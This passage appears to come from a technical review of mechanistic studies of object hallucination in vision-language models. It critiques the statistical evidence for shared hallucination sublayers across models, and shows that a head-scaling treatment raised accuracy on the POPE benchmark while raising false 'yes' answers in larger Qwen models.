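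The description is loose enough to fit models whose hallucination sublayers are in quite different places. In Qwen3-VL, the three strongest are all in the last tenth of the network. In InternVL3-14B they are all in the first third, and in Llama they lie between 18% and 49% of the way through. Finding two groups in every model is also less surprising because the researchers grouped the sublayers by the sign of their effect.

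The main statistical evidence that the layouts are the same is that Fisher's exact test found no significant difference between them, with p-values from 0.23 to 1.00 for six pairs of models. But a test on so few sublayers can easily miss a real difference. For example, if 4 of 6 hallucination sublayers were early in one model and 8 of 20 in another, the shares would be 67% and 40%, but the p-value would be about 0.37. A claim that the layouts are the same needs an estimate of how large a difference the data can exclude.

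The finer comparison gave the opposite result. Liu and colleagues rescaled the models to the same depth and correlated the effects of sublayers at matching points, which gave correlations from −0.33 to 0.24. An equivalence test found the correlations negligible for two pairs of models, and the researchers call the other four inconclusive. But the 95% confidence intervals for those four exclude zero, and three of the correlations are negative. For InternVL3-8B and Llama, the interval runs from −0.47 to −0.18, which would mean that sublayers at the same relative depth tended to have opposite roles. The published p-values appear to assume about 100 independent points per model, but InternVL3-8B has only 56 sublayers, so the intervals are probably too narrow and the p-values too small.

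InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B, which belong to the same family, were no more similar to each other than models from different families. A list of sublayers from one is therefore a poor guide to the other, and anyone who wants to intervene on the larger model has to search it separately.

### Larger models

Most of the evidence comes from models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Rudman and colleagues warn that the heads they identified may not carry over to much larger models. Yang and colleagues report that their analysis also holds for MiniGPT-4, but they describe that model as 7B too.

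Liu and colleagues tested two InternVL3 models. The 8B model had 6 hallucination sublayers out of 56, and the larger model had 16 out of 96. In the larger model, scaling these sublayers down affected POPE results less than it did in the 8B model and had almost no effect on AMBER results. Two models are too few to attribute these differences to size.

Qian and colleagues applied their method, AllPath, to the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Besides the head scaling described earlier, AllPath amplifies heads that attend to the relevant part of the image. The 72B model has five times as many heads as LLaVA-1.5-7B, so they selected five times as many. They report that accuracy and F1 on POPE improved consistently.

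Like accuracy and the share of "yes" answers, these two figures are enough to calculate both kinds of error:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{F1} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})}{1 - \text{F1}}, \qquad \text{false-yes rate} = \text{recall} + 1 - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

The table applies these formulas to the adversarial questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.9% → 82.8% | 76% → 79% | 15% → 13% |
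| Qwen-VL-Chat | 80.5% → 82.4% | 73% → 78% | 12% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.5% → 86.6% | 76% → 84% | 5% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.6% → 85.7% | 76% → 86% | 5% → 14% |

The treatment reduced false "yes" answers only in LLaVA. In the 72B model it almost tripled them, and accuracy held up because the model also recognised more real objects. The same happened on the easier questions, where the false-yes rate rose from about 1% to 4% with random objects and from 3% to 8% with popular ones. The method replicated if success means higher accuracy, but it failed as a treatment for object hallucination in the larger model.

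Size is probably not the main reason, since the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL shows the same pattern. Before the treatment, both versions answered "yes" too rarely. They missed about a quarter of the objects that were present, but answered "yes" for only 5% of the absent ones, compared with 15% for LLaVA. When a model answers "yes" too rarely, a treatment that gives visual evidence more weight may help mostly by making it answer "yes" more often.

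The procedure sometimes has to be changed for a new model. Heads in Qwen-VL-Chat attend to most of the image whatever the question, so Qian and colleagues had to drop the part of their image score that penalises attention for absent objects. With this change, CHAIR-S fell from 43.4% to 34.2% and the captions became only slightly shorter. A paper that reports success in several models should state which settings it adjusted for each.

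All of these experiments used still images and models with public weights. Ablation and patching require access to the network's internal activity, and companies that offer closed models generally let users see only the output, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. Outsiders can test whether a closed model repeats a false count or says an absent chair is present, but only the company, or researchers it gives internal access, can check whether these mechanisms exist in that model.
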